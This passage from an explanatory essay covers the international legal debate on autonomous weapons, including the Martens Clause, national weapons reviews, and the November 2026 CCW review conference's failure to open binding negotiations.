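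In the Lieber Institute's *Life, Love & Lethality* (2023), Leins and Durham ask which human acts people should never hand over to machines. They compare automated killing with fertility treatment and gene editing, which societies have debated at length. In 2015, for example, scientists called for a temporary moratorium on some uses of the gene-editing technique CRISPR. They find the discussion of automated killing narrower and more technical, and they want to return to the Martens Clause, with its appeal to humanity and the public conscience.

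A weapons reviewer probably could not answer their question. Buchan accepts that the clause would greatly constrain weapons that target people autonomously if it were a separate legal test, but he thinks state practice supports using it only to interpret other rules. Leins told the United States Studies Centre, more bluntly, that if most people go "ew", you probably shouldn't do it. That may be a fair guide to conscience, but it would help a reviewer little when people in different countries disagree.

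States have tried to settle such questions together under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose members decide by consensus. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported using an expert group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 had backed a joint statement to that effect. At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, seven countries led a push to open negotiations. Halfway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the ICRC urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

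The push failed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the agreement a "significant achievement".

In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes the last night of drafting. At about 2 a.m., the text still proposed to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to those words, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he blames the United States as well as Russia.

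Earlier in the week, delegates had discussed an instrument that would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This is close to Leins's view of the law, but Løvold presents it as one of the steps that weakened the text. Leins objects that people call for new law to avoid existing law, while some states in Geneva may have appealed to existing law to avoid new rules. Leins and Durham did not take sides on a ban in their 2023 essay.

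Even with a treaty, states would still need national reviews. If the treaty required meaningful human control, someone would have to decide whether an analyst with 86 buildings to check in an hour has it. Leins and Kaspersen advise people to challenge the phrase "meaningful human control" whenever they hear it by asking what it means for a specific system. Buchan also holds that a state must review its weapons again when its legal obligations change, so new binding rules would require another review of software already in service.
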